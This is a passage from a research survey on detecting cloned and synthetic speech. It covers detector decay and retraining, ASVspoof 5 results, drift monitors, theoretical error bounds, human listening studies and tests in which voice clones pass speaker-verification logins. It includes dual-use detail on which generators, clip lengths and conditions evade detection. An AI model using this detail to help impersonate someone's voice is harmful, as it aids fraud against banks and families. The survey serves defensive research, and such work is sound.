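Detectors tend to do worse when the clip they are judging is shorter. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) reports that nine detectors made more errors as clips got shorter, especially below two seconds. *Fake-Mamba* (2025) reports an EER of 9.44% for its best version on clips under three seconds. Li and colleagues gave the ASVspoof 5 baseline ten seconds of each clip instead of about four, and its EER on one set of test clips fell from 16.3% to 12.3%. A scammer who says only a few words is therefore harder to catch,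 regardless of how much of the victim's speech the scammer had.

The length of the enrollment audio probably has little direct effect on detection. The vocoders in AUDETER worked from the complete original recording, so their output kept the speaker's voice almost exactly, yet the old detector still caught most of MelGAN's fakes. Likeness to the original speaker also did not explain the differences that Mao and colleagues found. Grad-TTS and Matcha-TTS were equally poor at matching the original speakers and used the same vocoder, but one of the XLS-R detectors had an EER of 2.3% on Grad-TTS and 49.9% on Matcha-TTS.

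The enrollment audio might affect detection indirectly, making it easier or harder. Very short audio might cause a system to make more mistakes, which would help a detector. In the test by Jia and colleagues, however, clones made from one second of speech sounded slightly more natural than those made from ten, and the Turkish system in *Alania-2* broke down on recordings of a minute or more. Some systems also copy the echo and noise of the enrollment audio, which might hide the traces of synthesis or add to them.

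The choice of voice also affects detection, for reasons nobody has fully explained. When Wang and colleagues had OpenVoice V2 read the same audiobook sentences in five stock voices, the EER of XLS-R with SLS ranged from 17% to 47%. An experiment on length would therefore have to use the same speakers throughout.

A clone's likeness to the person does matter for detectors that compare a clip with known recordings of that person. *Training-Free Deepfake Voice Recognition by Leveraging Large-Scale Pre-Trained Models* (2024) describes one that flags a clip if none of the recordings is similar enough. Adding known recordings makes real clips easier to recognize because a close match is more likely, while the best match for a fake hardly changes. A closer clone should be harder for this method to catch, so having more of the person's speech to clone from could help the attacker.

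For ordinary detectors, the two trends more likely share a cause. Developers have trained larger models on far more speech and changed how those models produce sound. These changes allow closer copies from a short clip and replace the traces that older detectors learned. But a system that needs less speech to clone a voice isn't always harder to detect. XTTS v2 clones voices from a few seconds of speech, yet the detector in Wang and colleagues' test caught it far more reliably than it caught VITS, an older system without that ability.

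Researchers could run a simple, direct test of whether the length of the recording used to clone a voice affects detection. They would clone the same people with one system from 3, 10 and 30 seconds of speech, have every clone read the same sentences, and run the same detector on each set of clones and the same real recordings. If the detector's error rate stayed the same, we could not infer anything about detection just from a further drop in the seconds needed. If it changed, the relation would have to be measured separately for each system, since systems differ so much in how much a longer recording improves the likeness.

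## Whether retraining lets detectors catch up

The claim that detectors are losing ground can mean that a detector becomes less accurate if it isn't updated, that updates come too late or restore only part of its accuracy, or that no detector will work in the long run. Good evidence shows that detectors become less accurate without updates, but the evidence on how well updates restore accuracy is mixed. The claim that detection must eventually fail rests mostly on argument.

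### Decay without an update

Detectors trained on fakes from 2019 did much worse on most newer generators, but many of those tests also changed the speakers or the recordings. Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) kept both the same in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*. They used F5-TTS to generate sentences in the voices of audiobook readers, trained part of F5-TTS further, and used the updated version to generate the same sentences in the same voices.

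XLS-R with SLS, the detector that did badly on 2025 systems in AUDETER, had an EER of 15.46% on the original version and 19.42% on the updated one. On VCTK voices, its EER rose only from 3.45% to 4.09%. Two other detectors also did worse on the updated version for both sets of voices. Loudness explained part, but not all, of the increase in some of these tests.

The update did not make the clones closer to their targets. Both versions used the same enrollment audio, and their similarity scores on the audiobook voices were 0.724 and 0.725. A generator can therefore become harder to detect with no change in likeness or in how much speech it needs.

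Stronger detectors seem to lose accuracy more slowly. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, tested one such detector, which has about 2 billion parameters and was trained on both ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. The fakes came from MLAAD, a public collection that adds new text-to-speech systems with each version. The detector's EER rose from 0.40% on the earliest group of systems to 6.42% on the latest.

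### ASVspoof 5 scores from 2024 to 2026

The ASVspoof 5 test clips have not changed since 2024, so later scores on them show how well newer detectors handle that year's fakes. But the training rules have varied. In the contest's closed condition, teams could train only on the official clips and could not use pretrained models, as *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) explains. In the open condition, they could use outside data and pretrained models, as long as none of that data overlapped with the test.

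The closed entry from Li and colleagues, with an EER of 20.45%, ranked eighth among closed entries on the contest's main measure, according to the organizers, Wang and colleagues. The top closed entry had an EER of 8.61%, and the top open entry had an EER of 2.59%.

Two detectors from October 2026 both scored 3.60%. Farhadipour, Madikeri and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning*. They trained it only on the ASVspoof 5 clips, but built it on a model already trained on 4.5 million hours of speech, so the closed rules would have excluded it. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026) built the other on XLS-R in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*.

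Commercial detectors now do much better. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, report an EER of 0.14% for their company's product, which made 521 mistakes on 680,774 clips. They also list four rival products at 0.38% to 0.79%, but those scores come from an academic leaderboard that may use only part of the test.

| System | Date | What it could learn from | EER |
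|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 2024 | official clips | 29.12% |
| Li and colleagues, closed entry | 2024 | official clips | 20.45% |
| Best closed entry | 2024 | official clips | 8.61% |
| Best open entry | 2024 | official clips, outside data, pretrained models | 2.59% |
| Prokeš and colleagues | October 2026 | official clips, pretrained model | 3.60% |
| Farhadipour and colleagues | October 2026 | official clips, pretrained model | 3.60% (telephone version of the test) |
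| Four commercial detectors | late 2026 | whatever the company chose | 0.38% to 0.79% |
| ARCAS 290M | late 2026 | whatever the company chose | 0.14% |

The drop from 20.45% to 3.60% is weak evidence of progress over those two years, because much of it comes from a pretrained model and the best open entry of 2024 was already lower. The drop from 2.59% to 0.14% is more impressive. But although the 16 attacks in the final test were new to the contestants, any developer can now download several of the systems behind them, such as YourTTS and XTTS, and use them to make training clips. The score shows that a company can catch up with the fakes of 2024, which is easier than keeping up with new ones.

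Farhadipour and colleagues also trained their detector on speech compressed with all seven codecs in their test, an advantage a bank would not have. Their version of the test left out MP3 and the neural codec, which in combination were the hardest condition for ARCAS.

Neither detector did worse on the newer cloning system, XTTS. Farhadipour and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.48% on XTTS and 7.74% on YourTTS, which is two years older. YourTTS also accounted for 146 of the 302 fakes that ARCAS missed.

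### What repeated use does to a test

Scores on a public test set tend to improve even if nobody trains on its clips. A team that tries twenty designs, scores each on the test and publishes the best has picked the one that suits the test's 16 attacks. Other teams then copy that design's features. Each published score may be accurate for the test and still overstate how well the detector would catch new fakes.

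The contest organizers limited this by allowing each team one submission on the full test. Before that, teams could submit up to four times a day and see their scores on a subset. The closed system from Li and colleagues scored 8.01% on the subset, which the team had also used to combine its models, and 20.45% on the full test. The entry described in *ASASVIcomtech* scored 18.63% on the subset and 28.41% on the full test.

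Tuning to the subset may have contributed to this increase, but the subset was also evidently easier than the full test, since the organizers' baseline error rate rose too, from 16.32% to 29.12%. These figures therefore can't show how much tuning contributed, or how much two more years of reuse have helped later detectors.

Tests with secret answers avoid the problem. One of these is a leaderboard that the company Podonos runs using recent voice clones. Selvarajan and colleagues report that ARCAS came first among 28 systems on it, with 99.93% accuracy.

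### A new family of fakes

A detector that scores well on ASVspoof 5 may still do poorly on fakes made another way. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (February 2026), Xiao, Lux and colleagues made fakes with six recent text-to-speech systems that, like VALL-E, generate audio codes. Because people also use codecs to compress ordinary recordings, the test included real speech that a codec had encoded and rebuilt. The researchers trained two detectors of the same design (XLS-R with a classifier called AASIST), one on ASVspoof 5 and the other on their own clips.

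| Training clips | EER, ASVspoof 5 test | EER, codec test | EER, codec test without rebuilt real speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 9.07% | 43.13% | 33.09% |
| New codec set | 51.63% | 20.35% | 10.67% |

Training on the new fakes cut the error on them by more than half, but the resulting detector was no better than guessing on the older ASVspoof 5 fakes, partly because it was not trained on them. It was also trained on only 18,000 clips, compared with about 182,000 for the first detector. A developer would normally add the new clips to the old ones, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this. Their result shows that training on either set alone does not prepare a detector for the other, but a detector trained on both might handle both.

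Training details matter a lot too. Prokeš and colleagues also combined XLS-R with AASIST and trained it on ASVspoof 5, but their version had an EER of 3.60% on that dataset, compared with the 9.07% above.

The second detector was trained without clips from two of the six systems, Chatterbox and Llasa. Its EER was 9.25% on Chatterbox and 23.75% on Llasa. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to a component that Chatterbox shares with CosyVoice 2, which was in the training set.

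### How much retraining restores

Shin and colleagues updated F5-TTS, then retrained the XLS-R with SLS detector on about 2,580 real clips from 20 people, each paired with a fake from the updated system. Training on audiobook clips cut the EER on the updated system's audiobook clones from 19.42% to 1.71%, while training on VCTK clips cut it to 7.46%. The retrained detectors also did much better on the original F5-TTS, although the new training clips included none of its output.

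Both retrained detectors lost some accuracy on other data. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips of public figures from the internet, the EER rose from 7.46% to 9.53% after training on VCTK and to 10.66% after training on audiobooks.

Wang, Ge and Yamagishi measured how much new speech an update requires. They updated their large detector with between half an hour and eight hours of fakes, plus the same amount of real speech, and tested it on the latest MLAAD systems. Before any update, its EER on those systems was 6.42%.

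| Fake speech used for the update | From the earliest systems | From the second-latest group | From the latest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 6.38% | 6.37% | 6.35% |
| 2 hours | 6.39% | 5.64% | 5.36% |
| 4 hours | 5.92% | 3.22% | 2.23% |
| 8 hours | 3.99% | 1.52% | 0.57% |

A developer can generate eight hours of fakes overnight with any downloadable system. The 0.57% error is a best case, however, because the update and the test used different clips from the same systems. Updating the detector with fakes from the second-latest group brought the error down to 1.52%, which is better evidence of how it would perform on generators the developer hasn't seen.

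Even retraining on fakes from the earliest systems lowered the error to 3.99%, achieving about 40% of the full improvement. The detector presumably learned little about the latest generators from those fakes, so some of the gain probably came from adapting to MLAAD's real recordings.

Detectors need many updates, and each one can undo some of what the detector learned before. In *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, Xiao and Vu (2026) updated three detectors on 19 generators in sequence and compared four ways of updating. Mixing a fixed number of old clips with the new ones worked most reliably, regardless of the order of the generators. Another method, which kept no old clips and penalized the updated detector for giving different answers from the previous version, sometimes did much worse with the smaller detectors.

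They also found that the recordings used to train a generator mattered at least as much as its design. Ten of the 19 generators were trained on the same woman's audiobook readings. Detectors trained on one or two of these usually made almost no errors on the rest, including those with quite different designs. Adding more generators to a detector's training set may therefore help less than it seems to if they were all trained on the same voice.

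Frequent retraining also helps detectors of fake images and video. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe detectors that their company, BitMind, keeps retraining with material from an open contest between people who make fakes and people who detect them. The organizers refresh the contest's fakes about every four hours. On images from generators missing from an older version's training data, AUC (0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.842 for that version to 0.902 for a later one. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. Later versions may have trained on fakes from some of those generators, so these gains show the benefit of fresh data more than an ability to detect unfamiliar fakes.

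None of these experiments measured how long a detector stays vulnerable before it is updated. That probably depends on whether the attacker's generator is public. A defender can train on a public generator the day it comes out, but has to wait until someone finds examples from a private one and recognizes them as fake.

### Knowing when an update is due

A bank doesn't find out right away which of its callers were fake, so it can't track its detector's error rate in real time. Drift monitoring instead looks for speech that differs from the detector's training data. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi compared a detector's internal numbers for new fakes with those for a reference set. The difference was usually larger for newer generators, even when the detector still caught all their fakes. But the method only compares clips already known to be fake, so someone has to label them first.

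Prokeš and colleagues removed that requirement. Their monitor works alongside a finished detector:

1. The detector turns each of its training clips into a list of 1,024 numbers, and the monitor records the average and spread of these lists, separately for real and fake clips.
2. For a new clip with list *z*, the monitor computes its distance from each group as *d* = √((*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)), where *μ* is the group's average and Σ describes its spread. A difference counts for less in directions where the training clips already varied a lot.
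3. A clip is close to a group if its distance is within the range that covers 95% of that group's training clips.
4. If the clip is close to just one group, the system accepts the detector's verdict. If it is close to both or neither, the system sends the clip for review.

Without the monitor, one detector trained on ASVspoof 5 accepted 59% of the fakes in the 2019 test as real, and another accepted 62% of the fakes in In-the-Wild. With the monitor, the share of fakes that got through without review fell below 1% in every test.

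The monitor flagged 78% to 81% of the ASVspoof 5 test clips for review, even for detectors trained on that dataset, and more than 95% of the 2019 clips for the same detectors. Prokeš and colleagues found that real recordings, as well as fakes, had drifted, probably because of compression and varied recording conditions. They suggest the strict setting for forensic work, where a wrong verdict is worse than an extra review. A detector would be of little use on a phone line if four out of five callers still had to be sent to a human.

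Their figures also show that training on a newer dataset can make a detector worse. One design had an EER of 7.31% on In-the-Wild when trained on the 2019 clips and 18.18% when trained on ASVspoof 5.

### Do conditions multiply faster than training data?

Berisha and colleagues argue that retraining can never catch up because the conditions a detector faces multiply. If a detector needs *n* clips for every combination of conditions, the total is

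clips needed = *n* × devices × environments × codecs × speaking styles × languages × generators × …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 devices, 5 kinds of background, 8 codecs, 4 speaking styles, 20 languages and 30 generators. They make 960,000 combinations, and one more generator adds 32,000. Developers add clips one batch at a time, so the gap between the possible combinations and those their clips cover, which Berisha and colleagues call "coverage debt", keeps growing. Some combinations, such as those in private bank calls, are also hard to record, and an attacker can look for whichever one the detector handles worst.

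They add that detection is harder than other speech tasks. A speech recognizer, for example, can apply what it learned in one setting to another because the sounds of a language stay much the same, but the traces a detector relies on change with the generator.

The formula gives the right total only if detectors need training on every combination, and the retraining experiments suggest that they don't. Shin and colleagues improved detection of cloned audiobook readers by training on VCTK voices. Training on one group of MLAAD systems helped detectors recognize the next group. Xiao and Vu raised the number of real speakers from 3 to 2,339 and found that it made little difference for three of their four methods, so the number of speakers may hardly belong in the formula.

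But ARCAS, which has nearly solved ASVspoof 5, does much worse on some other recordings. On social media clips in 14 languages, it had an EER of 11.05%, and it caught 97% of the Spanish fakes but only 57% of the Portuguese ones. In another test, it flagged 22% of real Polish speech as fake, but no more than 5% of real speech in any other language. It caught 99.8% of one set of recent voice clones in their original form, but only 58% after they were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded.

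These failures support a weaker version of the argument. Developers can cover many combinations without collecting clips for each, but a bank can't tell from average accuracy how its detector will do on the calls a fraudster chooses to make.

### Will real and fake speech overlap?

Berisha and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training data would not let detectors avoid all errors. They expect more synthetic clips to be indistinguishable from real ones as generators improve, especially after noise or compression has removed detail.

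Total variation distance (TV) measures how well the best possible detector could separate real speech from fake. It is the largest difference that any detector could achieve between the share of fakes it flags and the share of real clips it flags. TV is 0 if real and fake speech have exactly the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

A detector at a given threshold is one of these rules, and it misses every fake that it doesn't flag. Therefore

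false alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (share of fakes flagged − share of real clips flagged) ≥ 1 − TV

At the equal error rate, the two rates on the left are the same, so

EER ≥ (1 − TV)/2

If TV is 0.90, no detector can have an EER below 5%. If TV is 0.10, none can get below 45%.

The bound also gives a minimum TV for any detector's EER. An EER of 5% means that TV is at least 0.90, because a rule that separates the clips that well exists. With an EER of 45%, we know only that TV is at least 0.10. It could still be 0.99 if the detector looks for the wrong things. A high error rate is therefore only weak evidence that real and fake speech are alike.

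In the codec test, the detector trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 43.13%, which guarantees a TV of at least 0.14. Retraining reduced the EER on the same clips to 20.35%, which guarantees at least 0.59. Because the clips had not changed, at least that much separation existed before retraining. The 0.14% EER that ARCAS scored on ASVspoof 5 implies a TV above 0.997 for that test. Some of that separation may come from accidents in how people built the dataset, which would not help against a real fraudster.

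So far, most of the errors in these tests seem to occur because detectors miss differences that exist. Those differences may not last. Total variation distance (TV) depends on which real and fake speech we compare, and an attacker can choose the generator. Sending both kinds of speech through the same phone line can reduce TV but can't increase it.

Neural codecs could also make real speech harder to tell from fake speech. When Xiao and colleagues expanded their training set with real clips rebuilt by the codec Mimi, labeled as real, the EER on the whole codec test fell from 20.35% to about 10.8%. But the EER rose from 7.50% to about 14.3% on fakes from CSM, which uses Mimi to produce its sound. Labeling the rebuilt clips as fake instead raised the overall EER to about 24.7%. If phone companies adopt such codecs, detectors will have to rely on traces that the codecs themselves do not leave.

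### Why longer clips can help

Researchers had a similar argument about AI-generated text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that a detector's AUC can be at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. At a TV of 0.10, the limit is about 0.6, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They argued that detection would become less reliable as language models came closer to human writing.

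Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit depends on how much text the detector sees. Unless the distributions of human and AI text are identical, small differences add up over a longer text or several samples. The amount of text needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so halving TV roughly quadruples the amount needed.

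The same reasoning applies to speech. Suppose a detector judges short segments one at a time and is wrong 45% of the time about both real and fake ones. If its errors on different segments are independent, a majority vote does better:

| Segments in the clip | Error rate of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 101 | 16% |
| 271 | 5% |

If each segment lasts a second, the detector needs about four and a half minutes of speech to cut its error rate from 45% to 5%. The bound still holds, but it now depends on the total variation distance between whole clips, which is much larger than the distance between single segments.

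Segments of a real call are not independent, because the voice, microphone and background noise stay the same throughout. A detector that misjudges one second will often misjudge the next, so more speech helps less than the table suggests. The attacker can also keep the message short. A bank can keep a caller talking, but someone who gets a ten-second voicemail has only ten seconds of speech to judge.

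Extra speech helps a detector only if that speech is also fake. Selvarajan and colleagues tested ARCAS on recordings in which a generator had replaced part of what a real person said. ARCAS caught 99.97% of clips that were entirely fake, 65% of those between a quarter and a half fake, and 4% of those less than a tenth fake. A detector that gives one verdict for a whole recording can therefore do worse on a longer one, because the real speech outweighs the altered words.

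## How well people and speaker verification tell a clone from the speaker

Someone who answers a phone call usually has no detector and must judge the voice by ear. A bank that lets customers log in by voice relies on speaker verification, which may not check for synthetic speech.

### The same listening game in 2021 and 2026

In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021) tested listeners with an online game. A player heard a clip, judged it real or fake, and then saw the right answer along with a detector's classification. Müller and Choong (2026) ran the game again with newer fakes for *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*.

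| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Generators | 13 | 138 |
| Fakes judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Players in 2026 caught almost as many fakes as those in 2021 but mistook many more real recordings for fakes. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of all speech.

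The detector's steady score is weak evidence that detectors have kept up. In 2021, a detector reached 95% partly by using the amount of silence in the clips, an accident of the dataset. Once Müller and colleagues removed that clue, a detector and the players did about equally well. The 2026 game used a different detector, trained on public and private data, and most of the game's fakes came from public collections. Even so, it got only 83.7% right on clips from generators that, like VALL-E, use a language model to predict audio codes.

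### Sensitivity and suspicion

A listener who called every clip fake would catch every fake without hearing any difference, so accuracy on fakes means little by itself. Signal detection theory separately measures how well listeners can tell real clips from fake ones and how readily they answer "fake". It assumes that each clip gives the listener some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions form a bell curve for real clips and a curve of the same width, shifted upward, for fakes. The listener says "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal cutoff.

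Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. We can calculate it from the answers:

d′ = *z*(share of fakes called fake) − *z*(share of real clips called fake)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A listener who hears no difference has a d′ of 0. A second number, *c*, measures bias:

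*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of fakes called fake) + *z*(share of real clips called fake)]

A negative *c* means that the listener leans toward "fake".

In 2021, players labeled 72.9% of fakes and 27.3% of real clips as fake, which gives a d′ of 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21 and a *c* of almost exactly 0. In 2026, they labeled 71.2% of fakes and 35.9% of real clips as fake, which gives a d′ of 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92 and a *c* of −0.10. Players had become slightly more suspicious and less able to tell real clips from fakes.

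If the players had only become more suspicious, d′ would have stayed at 1.21. They called 35.9% of real clips fake, and at that rate they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, because suspicion helps with fakes as much as it hurts with real speech. They caught 71%. A listener with a d′ of 0.92 and no bias would get about 68% of each kind right, so lower sensitivity accounts for about 5 points of the 8.6-point drop on real speech, and greater suspicion accounts for the rest. These figures are rough because they pool answers from players and generators that differed a good deal.

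Sensitivity also varied with the type of generator. The table uses the same real clips for every row.

| Generators in the 2026 game | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Language models that predict audio codes | 65.9% | 0.77 |
| Older designs such as Tacotron 2 | 75.4% | 1.05 |
| Flow-matching systems such as F5-TTS | 76.8% | 1.09 |
| ASVspoof 5 attacks | 85.9% | 1.44 |

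The two hardest groups are also among the easiest for a scammer to obtain. The fakes that are hardest for software to detect aren't always the hardest for listeners. F5-TTS and its relatives fooled an older detector in AUDETER more than half the time, but people caught them fairly easily.

### What else changed between the games

All the real recordings in 2021 came from ASVspoof 2019, which uses clean recordings of people reading sentences, but some in 2026 came from In-the-Wild, whose internet clips vary in sound quality. Players who mistook noise or compression for a sign of synthesis would have rejected more real clips in 2026 even if their hearing and their general trust in recordings had stayed the same.

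The fakes that people hear also change how they judge real speech. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 real recordings to three groups of 50 British listeners. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which sounded less human, and called 81% of the real recordings human. Another group heard them mixed with clones of the same 40 speakers and called 62% of the real recordings human. The third group heard them mixed with both kinds of fake and called 72% of the real recordings human.

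Lavan and colleagues ran these experiments within a week of each other in October 2024, so a change in public trust in recordings can't explain a 19-point difference. They suggest that listeners second-guess themselves when the fakes are convincing. The drop in the game, from 72.7% to 64.1%, is less than half as large, and better fakes could have caused all of it.

The share of fakes in the game may also have affected players' scores. Players were right 68.7% of the time overall in 2026, which is closer to their score on fakes than on real clips. If that figure is a plain average over judgments, about 65% of the judgments were of fakes, although under the rules it should have been half. Players who saw the right answer after every round could have learned that "fake" was the better guess.

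In both years, the game played fakes from the most convincing generators most often. If players had caught 60% of one generator's fakes and 95% of another's, they would hear the harder one about five times as often. This lowers players' score on fakes compared with an even mix of generators, and in 2026 the game had 138 generators to pick hard ones from, instead of 13.

The average player had more practice in 2021, completing 32 rounds compared with 20 in 2026. Müller and colleagues counted only people who finished at least ten rounds, while Müller and Choong counted anyone who finished five. In 2026, accuracy rose with practice, from 67.0% in people's first five rounds to 71.0% among those who had played more than 15, and leveled off after about 20 rounds. All the players were volunteers, most were fairly young, and some may have played in both years.

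The calculation therefore shows that the 2026 players found that year's clips harder to tell apart. It can't show how much of the change came from better generators, and it is only weak evidence that people now distrust real speech in daily life.

### Clones of particular people

Most of the fakes in the game didn't have to sound like anyone the player had in mind. Lavan and colleagues tested generic AI voices and clones separately. Listeners had a d′ of 1.30 when telling real voices from generic ones, but only 0.10 when telling them from clones made with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech per person. At a d′ of 0.10, an unbiased listener would be right about 52% of the time. When listeners heard all three kinds of voice together, their d′ for clones was 0.13.

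Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from every clip, real and cloned, which took away some clues. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) left such sounds in. They cloned 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each. Their 300 listeners correctly judged 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. That is close to the 0.65 for commercial services in the 2026 game.

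Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for clips of someone reading aloud and 77% for clips of someone answering a question. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. They also found that background noise didn't affect accuracy, though many listeners said they relied on it.

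Training may not help listeners much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after a brief session, listeners' brains responded differently to real and synthetic voices, but they still couldn't tell the voices apart.

### Whether the clone sounds like the same person

To test whether clones sound like their targets, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 American public figures, using clones from the company Cartesia. Each Cartesia clone was made from a single clip, and the study's recordings averaged about 12 seconds.

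| Pair of clips | Ordinary Americans, 2025: median listener's "same person" answers | Public figures, 2026: average share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips, same person | 100% | 69% |
| Real clip and clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Two real clips, different people with similar backgrounds or voices | 11% | 26% |

The two studies' results are closer than they look. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips with one web application, while Tang and Groh's clips of public figures came from separate interviews and podcasts, where the microphone and the speaker's mood can differ. When Tang and Groh took two segments from a single recording, the share of "same person" answers rose to 91%. On a scale where a stranger's score is 0% and the speaker's own score is 100%, the clones scored 81% in one study and 77% in the other.

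Speaker-recognition software matched clones to the people they copied more reliably than listeners, who heard a different person 41% of the time. Tang and Groh tested eleven models on their recordings. On real clips, the best four distinguished same-speaker pairs from different-speaker pairs with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.5% to 1.9%. When one clip in each pair was a clone, and counted as the voice of the person it copied, the EER rose only to 3.0% to 4.6%.

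When pairs of clips had the same high similarity score, listeners were less likely to hear the same person if one of the clips was synthetic. So a clone that scores as high as a real recording may still sound less like the speaker.

### People who know the speaker

Listeners who didn't know the speaker's voice made most of the judgments in these studies. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener couldn't pick the public figure's name from a list of four. The results may not apply to a scam call that imitates a grandson, because the person who answers has heard his voice for years.

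For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Of these participants, 47 rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and another 47 people who knew neither speaker rated the same clips. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same as the recordings or lower, and gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like the real voice.

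In a pilot experiment reported in *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), listeners responded faster to the voices of people they knew, and judged real and synthetic versions of those voices to be less alike than versions of strangers' voices. Both studies suggest that familiarity makes differences easier to notice. Neither measured how often a relative would accept a clone during a call, and listeners in both knew to pay attention to the voice.

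Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested speech closer to a scam call in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, although they used generic AI voices, not clones. Two AI voices and two human speakers delivered the same scripts, such as a warning about bank fraud, with identical hesitations and filler words. The 22 listeners were right 37.5% of the time. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

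A score well below 50% means that listeners heard a difference but misinterpreted it. Bhatti and colleagues report a d′ near 0, but 37.5% correct on equal numbers of real and fake clips corresponds to a d′ of −0.64 or lower. With only four voices, two unusually stiff human readers could produce that result, so it is weak evidence about other voices. The researchers also didn't send the clips through a phone line, which would remove some of the detail that listeners use.

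### Clones at a voice login

A voice login compares a caller's speech with recordings the customer made earlier and lets the caller in if the similarity score is above a threshold. The bank sets the threshold according to how often it is willing to admit a stranger. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set it to admit one stranger in 10,000. They then cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three systems that anyone can download, using 20 minutes of speech from each person.

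| Cloning system | Average similarity score | Share of clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 (text-to-speech) | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| GPT-SoVITS (text-to-speech) | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| RVC (voice conversion) | 0.558 | 43.1% |

A clone was thus thousands of times more likely to get in than a stranger using their own voice. The threshold gives little protection against clones because the bank sets it to keep out strangers, who rarely score near the customer. Hong and colleagues give typical scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for two real recordings of the same person, a range that overlaps with the clones' scores.

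The researchers trained the speaker-recognition model themselves, so the rates don't describe any particular bank's system. The rates also come from speaker adaptation with 20 minutes of speech, and a clone made from a few seconds might be accepted less often. Tang and Groh's results suggest that short recordings can still be enough, since clones made from a single clip scored much like real speech on widely used models.

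### Adding a detector to the login

A voice login that also runs a detector should admit the customer and reject both other people using their own voices and anyone using synthetic speech.

How the system combines the two scores matters. An average allows a high score on one check to make up for a low score on the other. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* describes a formula that avoids this:

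combined score = −log[(1 − *ρ*) × e^(−*a*) + *ρ* × e^(−*b*)]

Here *a* measures how strongly the evidence favors the customer over another person, *b* measures how strongly it favors the customer's real voice over a fake, and *ρ* is the expected share of fakes among callers who should not get in. Positive values of *a* and *b* favor the customer. If a good clone has *a* = 5 and *b* = −2, and *ρ* is 0.5, the average of *a* and *b* is 1.5, so a system that averages the scores and admits callers above zero would let the clone in. The formula gives −1.3 because the lower score dominates, so a system using it with the same threshold would reject the clone. In tests on ASVspoof 5, this nonlinear combination consistently worked better than a weighted sum.

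Farhadipour and colleagues use a simpler rule with a similar effect. They multiply the detector's estimate that the speech is real by a rescaled similarity score, so a low value on either check lowers the product. On ASVspoof 5, their speaker verifier had an EER of 4.27%, their detector 3.60% and the combined system 5.23%. The combined system's EER is the highest because it has to reject both other speakers and fakes with a single threshold.

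Under either formula, a caller using a clone gets in if the clone's voice matches the customer's and the detector rates it as real, because both scores are then high. Protection against good clones therefore depends almost entirely on the detector. Hong and colleagues' detector had an EER of 0.83% on the three cloning systems in its training data and 24.84% on eight other speech generators.

If 83% of clones pass verification and the detector misses 0.83% of them, fewer than 1 clone in 100 gets through both checks. If the detector misses 25%, about 1 in 5 gets through, and the bank also turns away a quarter of its real customers. These rough estimates assume that the two checks make mistakes independently and that clones from the unfamiliar generators pass verification equally often. Hong and colleagues recommend that banks require another form of identification besides voice.

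### Comparing a recording with many real ones

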